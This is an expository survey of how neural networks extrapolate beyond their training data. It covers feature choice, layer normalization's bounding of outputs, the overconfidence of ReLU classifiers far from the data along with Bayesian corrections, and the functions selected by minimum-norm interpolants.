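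Networks that summed over all nodes did worse, but their results in the runs with identical node features are weak evidence about extrapolation. In those runs, each node's vector is proportional to its degree, so the sum over nodes is proportional to the number of edges. A four-node star and a four-node path both have three edges, but their largest degrees are 3 and 2, so no choice of weights gives the right answer for both.

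The last experiment changes the input features instead. The task is to predict the velocities, a moment later, of three bodies that attract each other by gravity. The acceleration of body u is

C · Σᵥ mᵥ(xᵥ − xᵤ)/‖xᵥ − xᵤ‖³,

where m is mass, x is position and C is a constant. In training, the bodies were always at least 30 metres apart. In one test they were between 1 and 20 metres apart, and the pull at 1 metre is 900 times the pull at 30. In another, all the masses covered twice the training range. Networks that received only masses, positions and velocities extrapolated badly in both tests. Xu and colleagues then supplied mᵥ(xᵥ − xᵤ)/‖xᵥ − xᵤ‖³ for every pair of bodies, and the networks did better. This adds no information, since it can be computed from the other inputs, but it leaves only linear functions to learn. It is also the law of gravity, up to a constant.

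### Features that decide between hypotheses

Aguilar and colleagues reach a similar view by considering two functions that fit the training data equally well. In their account, the joint choice of input transformation, output transformation and the class of models fitted in between determines which function is selected.

One of their pairs is x² and 4^(x−1), which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 are 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns x² into a straight line, while taking the logarithm of y alone does the same for 4^(x−1). They fitted straight lines both ways to noisy data from x² between x = 1 and x = 2, and tested them up to x = 10. The error was 3.2% with both logarithms and over 9,999% with the logarithm of y alone.

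They compared networks and linear fits on several such problems. The table gives the average percentage errors beyond the training range.

| Target | Network, raw inputs | Network, right features | Linear fit, right features |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | 155.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| x² | 85.1 | 83.3 | 3.2 |
| Reaction rates of two chemicals | 24.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Orbital periods of exoplanets | 79.0 | 60.9 | 3.8 |

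The exoplanet training set had 1,881 planets within 0.5 astronomical units of their star (half the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the test set had 481 planets further out. The linear fit on logarithms gave an orbital period that grows with distance to the power 1.493, compared with 1.5 in Kepler's third law.

The right features helped the networks greatly only for the sine. The features sin x and cos x place every x on the same circle, so inputs from outside the training range land among the training examples. Logarithms only compress the range. Training inputs from 1 to 2 become 0 to 0.69, and an input of 10 becomes 2.30, so the network still has to extrapolate. The function left to learn is a straight line, but the conditions of Theorem 2 fail, if only because all the training inputs lie on one side of zero. Linear algorithmic alignment therefore doesn't guarantee that the network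 will continue the line correctly.

Features that are nearly right can also extrapolate badly. On a periodic function of several variables, the exact features gave an error of 0.008 beyond the training range, and raw inputs gave 0.554. Features with a frequency 10% too low gave 0.258, even though their error within the training range was slightly lower than that of the exact features (0.004 against 0.008). When Aguilar and colleagues applied the exact features to only some of four interacting variables, the error was 0.503 to 0.599, compared with 0.353 when they applied them to none.

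### Does the representation have to be exact?

Rocha and colleagues make the stronger claim that a system generalizes outside its training distribution only if its representation of an input is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. The representation's parts and operations must correspond to the mechanism's and preserve its relations on every admissible input. A program that computes x² by multiplying x by itself meets this criterion, apart from rounding, but a ReLU network fitted to x² doesn't, however small its error on the data.

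To extrapolate correctly, a wide network must be able to represent the true function, and the training data must distinguish that function from the others the network can represent. For example, a ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and it should recover the function and extrapolate with essentially no error if the training data include the bend at zero. A ReLU network could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but data from only three of the teeth don't show where the other bends are.

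These two conditions are not enough, because training also affects the result. Xu and colleagues found that networks failed to extrapolate |x| under some training settings. The calculation with biases is a clearer example. A ReLU network can represent y = x, and data that fill the interval from −1 to 1 are enough to identify the line, but in the kernel regime the learned function's slope still falls to 0.604 outside that interval.

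Under the criterion, exactness is necessary for generalization, but whether that is true depends on what "generalizes" means. If it means having a small error, bounded targets are a counterexample. The function tanh(x) is already 0.995 at x = 3 and never exceeds 1, so a sigmoid network that levels off at 0.98 is wrong by at most 0.02 at every larger x, although it has learned nothing about that region. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They also say that GraIL, a network that predicts missing links in a graph of facts, generalizes to new entities without being exact.

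The network that Aguilar and colleagues trained on sin x and cos x is a harder case. It fails the criterion because it is a fitted approximation, yet it was as accurate outside the training range as inside. Its input features repeat every 2π, so its error will be about the same at any distance, apart from rounding. The fit can be approximate as long as the periodicity is exact. Rocha and colleagues have a rule that an output inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. The rule holds here, but the fitted component never receives an input unlike its training data, so its limits cause only a small error that does not grow with distance.

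If "generalizes" means agreeing exactly with the mechanism on every input, these cases are no longer counterexamples, but the criterion is then nearly true by definition. Rocha and colleagues lean toward this definition when they write that high accuracy on a particular shifted test would not refute them. Their point about chains of computations holds under either definition, because an exact step adds no error for later steps to magnify. If each of 20 steps adds an error of 0.0001 and doubles the error it receives, the final error is about 105.

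### Who supplies the structure

All of these successes required someone to know the right structure in advance: that shortest paths use a minimum, that gravity follows an inverse-square law, or that a signal repeats. Xu and colleagues say that finding suitable non-linearities often takes expert knowledge or a search over models. Rocha and colleagues regard this dependence on human designers as a limit on what scaling alone can achieve.

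Data can help choose between candidate features. Aguilar and colleagues held back examples from just past the edge of the training window and picked the features that predicted them best. For a sine, this selected the periodic features in all 300 trials, while cross-validation within the window selected them in 81%. But the method needs data from outside the window, and the right features must be among the candidates.

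Networks don't reliably learn the features on their own. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained sequence models to predict labels that repeated with a fixed period, then tested them at later positions. When the models received sine and cosine features with the exact period, the average error at the new positions was below 0.22% for every architecture and period. When they had to learn the frequencies, the error was at least about 5.5%. The models could have expressed the correct frequencies, but gradient descent did not reliably find them.

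Differentiable inductive logic programming, which Rocha and colleagues discuss, is a more hopeful example. It uses gradient descent to search for a logical rule, then discards the network and runs the rule. Evans and Grefenstette, who developed it, trained it on integers from 0 to 6 and reported that the learned program worked on integers of any size. The system found the rule on its own, but only because its designers had restricted the search to logic programs.

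## What changes when the network contains layer normalization?

With layer normalization, a network's output levels off far from its data instead of growing in a straight line. Unlike the features for gravity, layer normalization requires no knowledge of the target.

Layer normalization acts on the activations z₁, …, z_m of one layer, separately for each input. It subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation s:

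z̃ⱼ = (zⱼ − μ)/s.

Layer normalization turns the activations (1, 2, 3, 6) into (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60), and turns (1000, 2000, 3000, 6000) into the same four numbers. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) call it an essential component of virtually all large transformer-based models. Some language models use a variant, RMSNorm, that rescales the activations without subtracting the mean.

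After layer normalization, the squares of a layer's m activations add up to at most m. The later layers therefore receive only bounded inputs, and with fixed weights their outputs are bounded too. This holds for every finite network whose whole signal passes through a layer normalization, whatever its weights. A transformer block also sends its signal along a path around the normalization, so the argument applies to a transformer only if there is a final normalization after the last block. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a method that gradually replaces the normalizations inside the network with a fixed rescaling, which does not bound the activations. By default the method keeps the final normalization, so the output stays bounded.

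This upper bound on the output depends on the weights and grows with the network's width. If the earlier small network has m hidden units, normally distributed random output weights and layer normalization before its ReLU units, the bound is about √m. It is therefore useless for an infinitely wide network, as counting linear regions was.

### Why the kernel stops growing

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime. They prove (Theorem 3.1) that for fully connected networks without layer normalization, some finite training set makes the expected output, averaged over random initial weights, unbounded. A single training example is enough, as the network with biases that learned the output 2 at x = 1 shows.

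The theorem doesn't imply that every training set has this effect. If all the training outputs are 0, the expected output is 0 everywhere. The growth can also cancel when the outputs are non-zero. In one dimension, for any three training inputs, some choice of non-zero outputs makes the final slope 0 on both sides.

By Theorem 3.2, one layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps K(x, x) below a constant C for every input x. Suppose, for example, that the small network with biases has a layer normalization between the weighted sums zⱼ = wⱼ·[x|1] and the ReLU units. When m is very large, the zⱼ have a mean close to 0 and a standard deviation close to ‖[x|1]‖, the length of the input with its appended 1. Normalization therefore replaces [x|1] by the vector u = [x|1]/‖[x|1]‖, which has length 1 for every x.

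The gradients change in the same way. The gradient with respect to wⱼ contains the factor [x|1], which grows with the input. Normalization introduces the factor 1/s, which shrinks at the same rate, and the product of the two is u. (Normalization also couples the units' gradients to one another, but this effect vanishes as m grows.) The kernel is then the earlier one without its two length factors, so it depends only on the angle θ between [x|1] and [x′|1]. It is never larger than 1, so C = 1. RMSNorm in the same position gives the same kernel because the mean tends to 0.

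In a deeper network, the normalization may come later. The activations that reach it grow with the input, and so does their standard deviation, by which the normalization divides the gradients passing back to earlier layers. The numerator and denominator of K(x, x) then grow at the same rate, so K(x, x) tends to a finite limit. *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) describes a related effect in transformers that apply one block repeatedly, where larger activations make the block's output less sensitive to changes in its input.

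For the single example x = 1 with output 2, the two networks give these predictions:

| x | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 3 | 3.728 | 1.667 |
| 10 | 10.031 | 1.412 |
| 100 | 91.828 | 1.299 |

With layer normalization, the prediction tends to a constant along every ray, and the constant depends on the ray's direction. Here it tends to 1.286 as x goes to +∞ and to −0.128 as x goes to −∞. The limit is not the last value in the data, and in this example the prediction falls as soon as x passes the training example.

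### How large the output can be

Theorem 3.3 turns the bound on the kernel into a bound on the expected output, for any training set with an invertible kernel matrix H. It follows from the fact that every kernel value is an inner product, K(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′), where ψ(x) is the vector of gradients at x. The prediction Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ) is therefore ψ(x)·q, with q = Σᵢ cᵢψ(xᵢ). Because the coefficients are c = H⁻¹y,

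‖q‖² = yᵀH⁻¹y ≤ ‖y‖²/λ ≤ n·(max|y|)²/λ.

Here n is the number of training examples, max|y| is the largest training output in absolute value, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. The length of ψ(x) is √K(x, x), which is at most √C. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so the expected output satisfies

|f(x)| ≤ max|y|·√(nC/λ).

The preprint by Ziomek and colleagues instead gives the bound as n·√(C·max|y|/λ), which cannot be right. Kernel regression is linear in the training outputs, so doubling them all doubles every prediction, but it raises the preprint's bound only by a factor of √2. With a single training example whose output is 4 and whose kernel value K(x₁, x₁) equals C, the preprint's bound is 2, but the network outputs 4 at that example. The corrected bound is 4. One source of the error is a step that bounds ‖y‖ by √(n·max|y|) instead of √n·max|y|. The error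 does not affect their main conclusion that the expected output stays bounded.

The bound is loose, though. The smallest eigenvalue λ is never larger than C, so the bound is at least √n times the largest training output. In one experiment by Ziomek and colleagues, with 40,132 training examples, this makes the bound at least 200 times the largest training output. They describe the result as a certificate of safety for critical tasks, but say that the bound may not be tight in the average case.

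The smallest eigenvalue, λ, shrinks when two training inputs lie close together. Suppose the small network with layer normalization has to output 2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = 1.1. Then λ is about 0.0087 and the bound is about 30. The actual prediction approaches −7.0 as x increases, which is well within the bound but more than three times as large in magnitude as any training output.

### Averages and minimizers

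The theorem bounds the average output over random initial weights, but individual networks vary around that average. In the example with one training point, the outputs of individual networks far to the right have mean 1.29 and standard deviation 0.47. Far to the left, where there are no data, the standard deviation is 0.71. These spreads stay finite because layer normalization also stops the random starting function from growing with distance.

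The network must also be infinitely wide and fully trained, and it needs biases. Without biases, a normalized first layer gives the same output for x and 2x, so the network couldn't fit different values at those two inputs. The main theorems cover ReLU and similar activations, and an extended version adds GELU. If the normalization comes directly after the first linear layer, the result also holds for many other architectures, including ones with convolutions or attention.

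Ziomek and colleagues then ask whether the bound needs any assumption about training. Their Proposition 3.4 shows that it does, because no single bound holds for all the networks that minimize the training loss. A version of their construction works for the one-example problem. Let the first layer compute the four numbers B, x, −x and −B, where B is a large constant. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is √((B² + x²)/2), which barely changes with x as long as x is much smaller than B. After normalization and ReLU units, the output layer can recombine the middle two numbers into

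f(x) = 2x·√(B² + 1)/√(B² + x²).

This gives exactly 2 at x = 1 for every B. With B = 1,000, it gives 199 at x = 100 and levels off near 2,000 as x grows. Each such network has a bounded output, but B can be arbitrarily large, so no single bound covers all of them. Gradient descent in the kernel regime doesn't reach these solutions because the weights barely move from their random starting values. The theorem doesn't rule out these solutions for networks that train outside that regime.

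### Curves, proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, with layer normalization at the first hidden layer, the second, both or neither. When trained on 100 points from a sine, a straight line or a parabola, the network without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. All three normalized versions levelled off soon after the edge, with little difference between them. The output of any finite network with layer normalization is bounded, so the informative result is how early the levelling off began.

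They also computed the kernel of these networks at the start of training, for pairs of inputs between −25 and 25. Without normalization, the kernel's values kept growing with the size of the inputs. With normalization, they were high when the two inputs had the same sign and low when the signs differed. The infinite-width kernel has the same pattern, because for large inputs θ is close to either 0 degrees, where that kernel equals 1, or 180 degrees, where it equals 0.

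The next test used 45,730 protein structures, each described by nine physical and chemical features. The networks predicted a root-mean-square distance between atomic positions, which measures how similar two structures are. They trained on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. The table gives R² for the remaining 10% and for the roughly 1,100 larger proteins.

| Model | Similar proteins | Larger proteins |
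|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization at both hidden layers | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| At the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| At the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network without normalization made more extreme predictions on the larger proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area. The ceiling on the normalized networks' predictions probably doesn't explain all of their advantage, because XGBoost, whose predictions are also bounded, did no better than the plain network (last row). XGBoost's predictions are bounded because it adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which can only return one of a fixed set of values. Ziomek and colleagues ran it with default settings, so tuning might have helped. The shape of the normalized networks' predictions just beyond the data may also matter.

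For the last test, Ziomek and colleagues used UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 photographs of faces labelled with age and ethnicity. A fixed image network converted each photograph into numbers, from which the other networks learned to predict age. They were trained on the faces labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian and tested on those labelled "Others". On this unseen group, R² was 0.47 with normalization at the first hidden layer only and 0.42 with it at both. Normalization at the second layer alone did worse than either, but still clearly better than none. Some of the designs used different learning rates, but the network with the best result used the same rate as the one without normalization.

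These results are averages over 250 training runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the theorem doesn't explain the difference, because it concerns how large an output can become, and there is no obvious reason why the face of someone from another group would produce numerically extreme inputs. The test inputs are more like new combinations of familiar features than points far from the data.

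### Bounded but wrong

A ceiling on a network's output makes its predictions worse when the true function keeps growing. Take the target y = x with training examples at 1 and −1. At x = 5, the small network without layer normalization predicts 3.45 and the one with it predicts 0.96. Further out, the normalized network's prediction falls towards 0.84, so its error grows at about the same rate as x. More data from the same interval would not change this, because every function in the normalized network's kernel class is bounded. Ziomek and colleagues also say that stable extrapolation need not be correct, that continuing a linear trend is right for some datasets, and that layer normalization does not solve the problem of extrapolation.

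A bounded output is most useful where extreme values are themselves harmful, as they can be with value estimates in reinforcement learning. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a controller that sets the voltages in a robot arm from camera images and then receives pixels brighter than any in its training data. The bound protects the arm only if it lies below the voltage that damages it, and a guarantee that is never tighter than √n times the largest training output will rarely show that it does.

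## Does a network's confidence fall as it leaves its data?

A bound on the output limits how wrong a network can be, but a user would also like some warning that an input is unfamiliar. Classifiers seem to give one. A classifier computes a score f_k(x) for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σᵣ e^(f_r).

The largest of these probabilities is called the confidence. With ten classes, it is 10% when all the scores are equal. That would be a sensible value far from the data, but in a ReLU network the confidence tends to 100% as the input moves away from the data.

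### Scaling an input up

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input x, the confidence at tx tends to 1 as t grows. Far enough along the ray, the network stays in one linear region, where the score of class k is

f_k(tx) = t(v_k·x) + a_k.

The gap between the scores of two classes therefore grows in proportion to t, unless their slopes are equal, and as the gap grows, the softmax confidence approaches 100%. With two classes and a gap of t, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is 99.3% at t = 5 and 99.995% at t = 10. The winning class is the one whose score rises fastest in that direction.

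The theorem requires that no two classes have the same slope vector v_k in any region, which Hein and colleagues call a very weak condition. It fails where every unit of a hidden layer is off, because all the scores are then constant. But for one hidden layer of m units with randomly drawn weights, a given direction leads to such a region with probability 2^(−m), so the exception hardly matters. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way of correcting overconfident classifiers, only makes confidence approach 1 more slowly. The argument fails with layer normalization because the scores are bounded, but a bound that permits a gap of 10 between scores still permits a confidence of 99.995%.

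Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by a growing factor until a trained network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values can't exceed 1. But when the researchers forced the scaled images back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of them still received more than 95% confidence.

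They then trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including noise images altered to raise the network's confidence. This increased the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on ordinary noise was now 10%, the minimum possible, but its average confidence on CIFAR-100 pictures, which it had not been trained on, was still 76.4%.

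### Keeping track of the other functions

The softmax confidence comes from one trained network and ignores all the other functions that fit the same data. A Gaussian process (GP) can take them into account. It serves as the prior, and keeping only the functions that agree with the training examples leaves the posterior. If K is the covariance function, H the table of its values between training inputs, and k(x) the list of its values between x and the training inputs, then without noise the posterior at x has

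mean = k(x)·H⁻¹y and variance = K(x, x) − k(x)·H⁻¹k(x).

The variance does not contain the training outputs y. For a fixed K, it depends only on where the training inputs are.

A stationary covariance function depends only on the difference between two inputs. The most common one, the RBF kernel, is e^(−‖x−x′‖²/(2l²)), where l sets the length scale. Far from the data, every entry of k(x) tends to 0, so the mean returns to the prior mean of 0 and the variance to the prior variance of 1. Hein and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers whose scores are weighted sums of RBF kernels. If there are ten classes, l² = 1/2, and the absolute differences between any two classes' weights sum to at most 10, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% once the input is at least 2.16 from the nearest training input.

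The covariance functions of infinite ReLU networks behave differently. For the small network with biases, K(x, x) is (x² + 1)/2, so the prior variance grows with distance from the origin. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) used the GP limit of deep networks, often called the NNGP, for exact Bayesian prediction.

Gradient descent gives a third answer, because networks trained from different random starts have their own mean and spread. (Using the NNGP kernel instead of the NTK in St-Arnaud and colleagues' formula for such networks would produce exact samples from the NNGP posterior.) The means and standard deviations below are for a single training example, x = 1 with output 2, and the RBF kernel uses l = 1.

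| x | RBF kernel | NNGP posterior | Networks trained in the kernel regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 ± 0 | 2.00 ± 0 | 2.00 ± 0 |
| 3 | 0.27 ± 0.99 | 4.05 ± 0.95 | 3.73 ± 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 11.46 ± 4.20 | 10.03 ± 4.26 |
| 100 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 107.58 ± 45.90 | 91.83 ± 46.57 |

In both ReLU columns, the spread grows in proportion to distance, but so does the mean. In the NNGP column, the mean settles at 2.31 times the spread on the right, where the training example is. If a positive output stood for one of two classes, the probability of that class would tend to 98.9% on the right and to 54% on the left, where the mean is small compared with the spread.

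*The role of a layer in deep neural networks* (2019) correctly describes the average over random starts as Bayesian inference with the NTK as covariance function. The description fails for the spread. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) note in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* that an ordinary ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starts, does not sample from any GP posterior. They add a fixed random function to each network, which raises the covariance at the start from the NNGP kernel to the NTK. The ensemble then samples from a GP posterior, and they prove that its predictions are more conservative than an ordinary ensemble's. In the example, the standard deviation at x = 100 rises from 46.6 to 76.1.

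### Certainty at any distance

The spread does not always grow, however. Without biases, the single example fixes the small network's output at 2x for every positive x, so the posterior standard deviation is 0 at both x = 3 and x = 1,000,000. If the true function is 2x², every such network in an ensemble will output 200 at x = 100, where the correct value is 20,000.

Exact Bayesian inference need not produce high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, illustrate this with a prior that contains only two functions, which differ at every input. A few observations rule out one of them, leaving no uncertainty at any input, even outside the data. They also computed exact posteriors for infinitely wide networks with common architectures and found that the uncertainty did not reflect where the training data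 lay. Finite Bayesian networks gave consistent results. Some architectures do better, such as those with cosine activations, which produce a kernel close to the RBF kernel.

D'Angelo and Henning also expect a trade-off between high uncertainty outside the data and good generalization. In the table, for example, the RBF kernel gives the most cautious prediction at x = 3, but also the least accurate one if the true function is 2x.

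Lee and colleagues reported that the NNGP's uncertainty was strongly correlated with its errors. But they measured this on test images from the same source as the training images, and their method rescales all inputs to the same length. Every input therefore has the same prior variance, so the experiment couldn't show how uncertainty changes as inputs grow.

### The Bayesian correction

Exact posteriors are out of reach for most networks of practical size. A cheap substitute is the Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution over the weights, centred on the trained values, with a covariance taken from the curvature of the training loss. The score at x then has a mean m and a variance v, and the probability of the first of two classes is the average of σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) over that distribution. The probit approximation replaces this average by

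σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that the confidence of a two-class ReLU network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights stays below a limit smaller than 1, however far the input is from the data. The proof approximates the network's prediction as σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)), where m and v are the mean and variance of its output. Far along a ray, the standard deviation √v grows linearly, just as the mean does, so the fraction inside σ tends to a constant. For example, if the mean and standard deviation both equal t, the fraction approaches √(8/π) ≈ 1.6 as t grows, and the confidence approaches about 0.83.

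| t | Trained weights only | With uncertainty about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 82.9% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 83.1% |

The right-hand column tends to σ(√(8/π)), or 83.1%. The exact average tends to 84.1%, the probability that a normal variable whose mean equals its standard deviation is positive, so the approximation ends up about one percentage point too low.

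Kristiadi and colleagues show that treating only the last layer this way is enough. The score is then w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the earlier layers and w has mean μ and covariance Σ. The mean score is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ in absolute value, and the variance is at least λ‖φ‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The length of φ cancels, so the confidence is at most σ(‖μ‖/√(πλ/8)). The derivation doesn't assume that x is far from the data, so a bound close to 50% would also limit the confidence on the training data. If λ is small, the bound is too close to 100% to be useful. With ‖μ‖ = 5 and λ = 0.01, it differs from 100% only after more than 30 decimal places.

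In experiments too, the last-layer correction lowered confidence both far from the data and on ordinary test images. On four two-class image tasks, ordinary networks had an average confidence of 98.8% to 100% on noise images scaled up by a factor of 100, and corrected networks had 50.6% to 67.5%. On ordinary test images, the correction lowered confidence from 99.9% to 79.4% for a pair of handwritten digits and from 94.5% to 66.7% for a pair of CIFAR-100 classes. It doesn't change the predicted classes, because it never alters the sign of the score. The noise comparison somewhat favours the method, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior partly by rewarding low confidence on uniform noise, then tested on scaled-up uniform noise.

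Their theory covers only two-class problems. With all ten digits and noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer correction left the confidence at 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, the correction reduced confidence to 17.4%.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, makes the confidence fall all the way to uniform by adding a GP built from infinitely many ReLU units whose bends are spaced evenly from the origin outwards. At distance t, a unit that bends at c contributes (t − c)² to the variance, and adding these up gives t³/3. A variance that grows like t³ outpaces the mean. Adding t³ to the variance in the table lowers the confidence at t = 100 from 83.1% to 54.0%.

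Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of ordinary Bayesian ReLU networks to their finite number of units. This can't be the whole explanation, because the NNGP has infinitely many units and its variance still grows only like t². The NNGP's bends cluster around the origin, so few new ones appear further out. The cubic GP fixes the overconfidence because its bends don't thin out with distance. It leaves the mean prediction unchanged and adds almost no variance near the origin, where the method assumes the data lie. In effect, it detects only inputs with large coordinates, so it would miss an unusual image with ordinary pixel values, such as a camel in a meadow.

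### Recent evidence

Later work confirms that the choice of model matters more than whether a method is called Bayesian. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty in two-class problems. Outside the training distribution, every fully connected ReLU network gave probabilities near 0 or 1, while a GP classifier and another nonparametric Bayesian model gave values around 0.5. The paper suggests that the extreme values may result from using ReLU networks for approximate inference.

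Linear growth can also make a model less confident far from its data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting the responses of single cells, relies on a theorem about models that convert each input to features with a ReLU network and then estimate how densely the training data fill that part of the feature space. As an input moves outward along almost any ray, its features grow without limit, so the estimated density, and with it the evidence for any prediction, tends to 0. The theorem assumes that the rows of the network's slope matrix are linearly independent in each linear region, a stronger condition than Hein and colleagues need. Because the density is estimated from features rather than inputs, an unfamiliar input still gets high evidence if its features resemble those of the training data.

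Rocha and colleagues tested whether disagreement within an ensemble shows when its predictions are unreliable. They trained ReLU networks on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and queried them at larger radii than any in training. The error was 2.42, but the networks' disagreement was only 9% of that, because they all extrapolated in straight lines in much the same direction.

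Their more elaborate test used the function sin(x² + y²), a radial chirp whose waves get closer together further out. The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter ring with radii from 1 to 2.2, and the queries had radii from 2.2 to 4. Because the function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u increases by 2π, 56.3% of the queries had the same answer as a point inside the training range. For example, a query with u = 8 has the same value as a point with u = 1.72. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43 on these queries, although the function stays between −1 and 1, and the disagreement among the networks was about a quarter of the error. The ensemble did about as badly on the other queries.

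Distance from the training data was no better a guide. Queries whose answers follow from periodicity were on average 1.16 from the nearest training point, against 0.82 for the rest, and the networks disagreed more about them. A detector that rejects distant inputs would therefore tend to reject these queries first.

Rocha and colleagues call such rejections false, but that judgment depends on already having the formula. The training range covers only 61% of one period, so the function never repeats within the data. The periodicity came from a search over formulas that could include the sine, which found sin(x² + y²). Many non-periodic functions fit the same points, so someone without that formula has good reason to reject the distant queries. Accepting the formula makes it possible to answer the remaining 43.7% as well. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the permitted operations,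 the search returned a wrong formula, and the only sign of trouble was an error on the training data far above the noise level.

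## Which function do the smallest weights select, between and beyond the data?

Weight decay, a routine part of training, adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the network that minimizes the total approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, which fits the data exactly with the smallest possible weights. In the small network with one example, that interpolant left half of the units unused. For single-input networks with biases and many training examples, several groups of researchers have worked out which functions these interpolants compute, including how those functions behave past the last data point.

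Most of this work uses a ReLU network with one hidden layer and an added straight line,

f(x) = px + q + Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ).

The penalty is ½ Σⱼ (aⱼ² + wⱼ²), so the line px + q and the biases bⱼ are free.

### From squared weights to changes of slope

Unit j bends the function at x = −bⱼ/wⱼ, where it changes the slope by aⱼ|wⱼ|. Halving wⱼ and bⱼ while doubling aⱼ leaves the function as it was but changes the penalty. A unit with w = 4 and a = 1 costs 8.5, for example, and the equivalent unit with w = 2 and a = 2 costs 4. In general ½(a² + w²) is at least |a||w|, with equality when a and w have the same size. The cheapest version of a unit therefore costs exactly the amount by which it changes the slope, and the cheapest version of a whole network costs the total change of slope along the line,

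∫ |f″(x)| dx,

where each bend counts as a jump in f′. A function that goes up, down and up again is expensive, and a straight line is free.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved this for networks of any width, including the infinite limit. Their network has no free line, so their formula has a second part:

cost = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

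The units max(0, x − c) and max(0, c − x) change the slope by the same amount at c and differ only by the straight line x − c. Swapping one for the other therefore tilts the whole function without making the weights larger. But a network with few bends has few units to swap, and then the second part of the formula determines how small the weights can be.

The free line matters even when the training points lie on y = x between −1 and 1. Without it, the network has to build x as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which has a weight penalty of 2. Following the line on the data and flattening out somewhere beyond them gives a smaller penalty. The minimum is 1, and every function that achieves it has end slopes between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so the network with the smallest weights eventually leaves the correct line on at least one side. With the free line, the minimizer is y = x everywhere. The second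 part of the penalty makes no difference when the slopes between neighbouring training points change by more in total than the sum of the two outermost slopes, as in the examples below.

The formula also gives another way to derive the straight-line behaviour that Xu and colleagues proved for the kernel regime. If the total change of slope is finite, the slope must approach a constant value at each end, however wide the network is.

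### Hanin's theorem

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, describes all the minimizers for the network with the free line. Order the training inputs as x₁ < x₂ < … < xₘ and let sᵢ be the slope of the straight segment from point i to point i + 1. At each point that has a neighbour on both sides, the sign of sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁ shows whether the data curve upward or downward there. Hanin calls this the discrete curvature. A piecewise-linear function that fits the data has the smallest possible cost exactly when it satisfies these conditions:

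- To the left of x₂ and to the right of xₘ₋₁, it follows the straight line through the two outermost points on that side.
- Between neighbouring points whose curvatures have opposite signs, or where either curvature is zero, it is straight.
- Between neighbouring points that both curve upward, it is convex (its slope never decreases). It lies on or below the segment that joins them and on or above the extended segments from either side. If both curve downward, the same holds upside down.

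Between two neighbouring points, the average slope has to equal sᵢ. The weights are smallest when the slope moves from s₁ towards sₘ₋₁ and turns back no further than the data require. If the slope varied between the last two points, it would have to be below the average in one part and above it in another, and no later point would require the excess. So the slope stays constant there and beyond the last point, where any bend would only increase the weights. Between two points where the data curve upward, the slope has to rise anyway, and it may do so early, late or gradually.

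Choosing the smallest weights limits how far out the last bend can lie, which the architecture alone does not. The earlier unit 50·max(0, x − 1000) adds 50 to the weight penalty, so no minimizer contains it. In any minimizer, the last bend lies no further out than the second-outermost training point.

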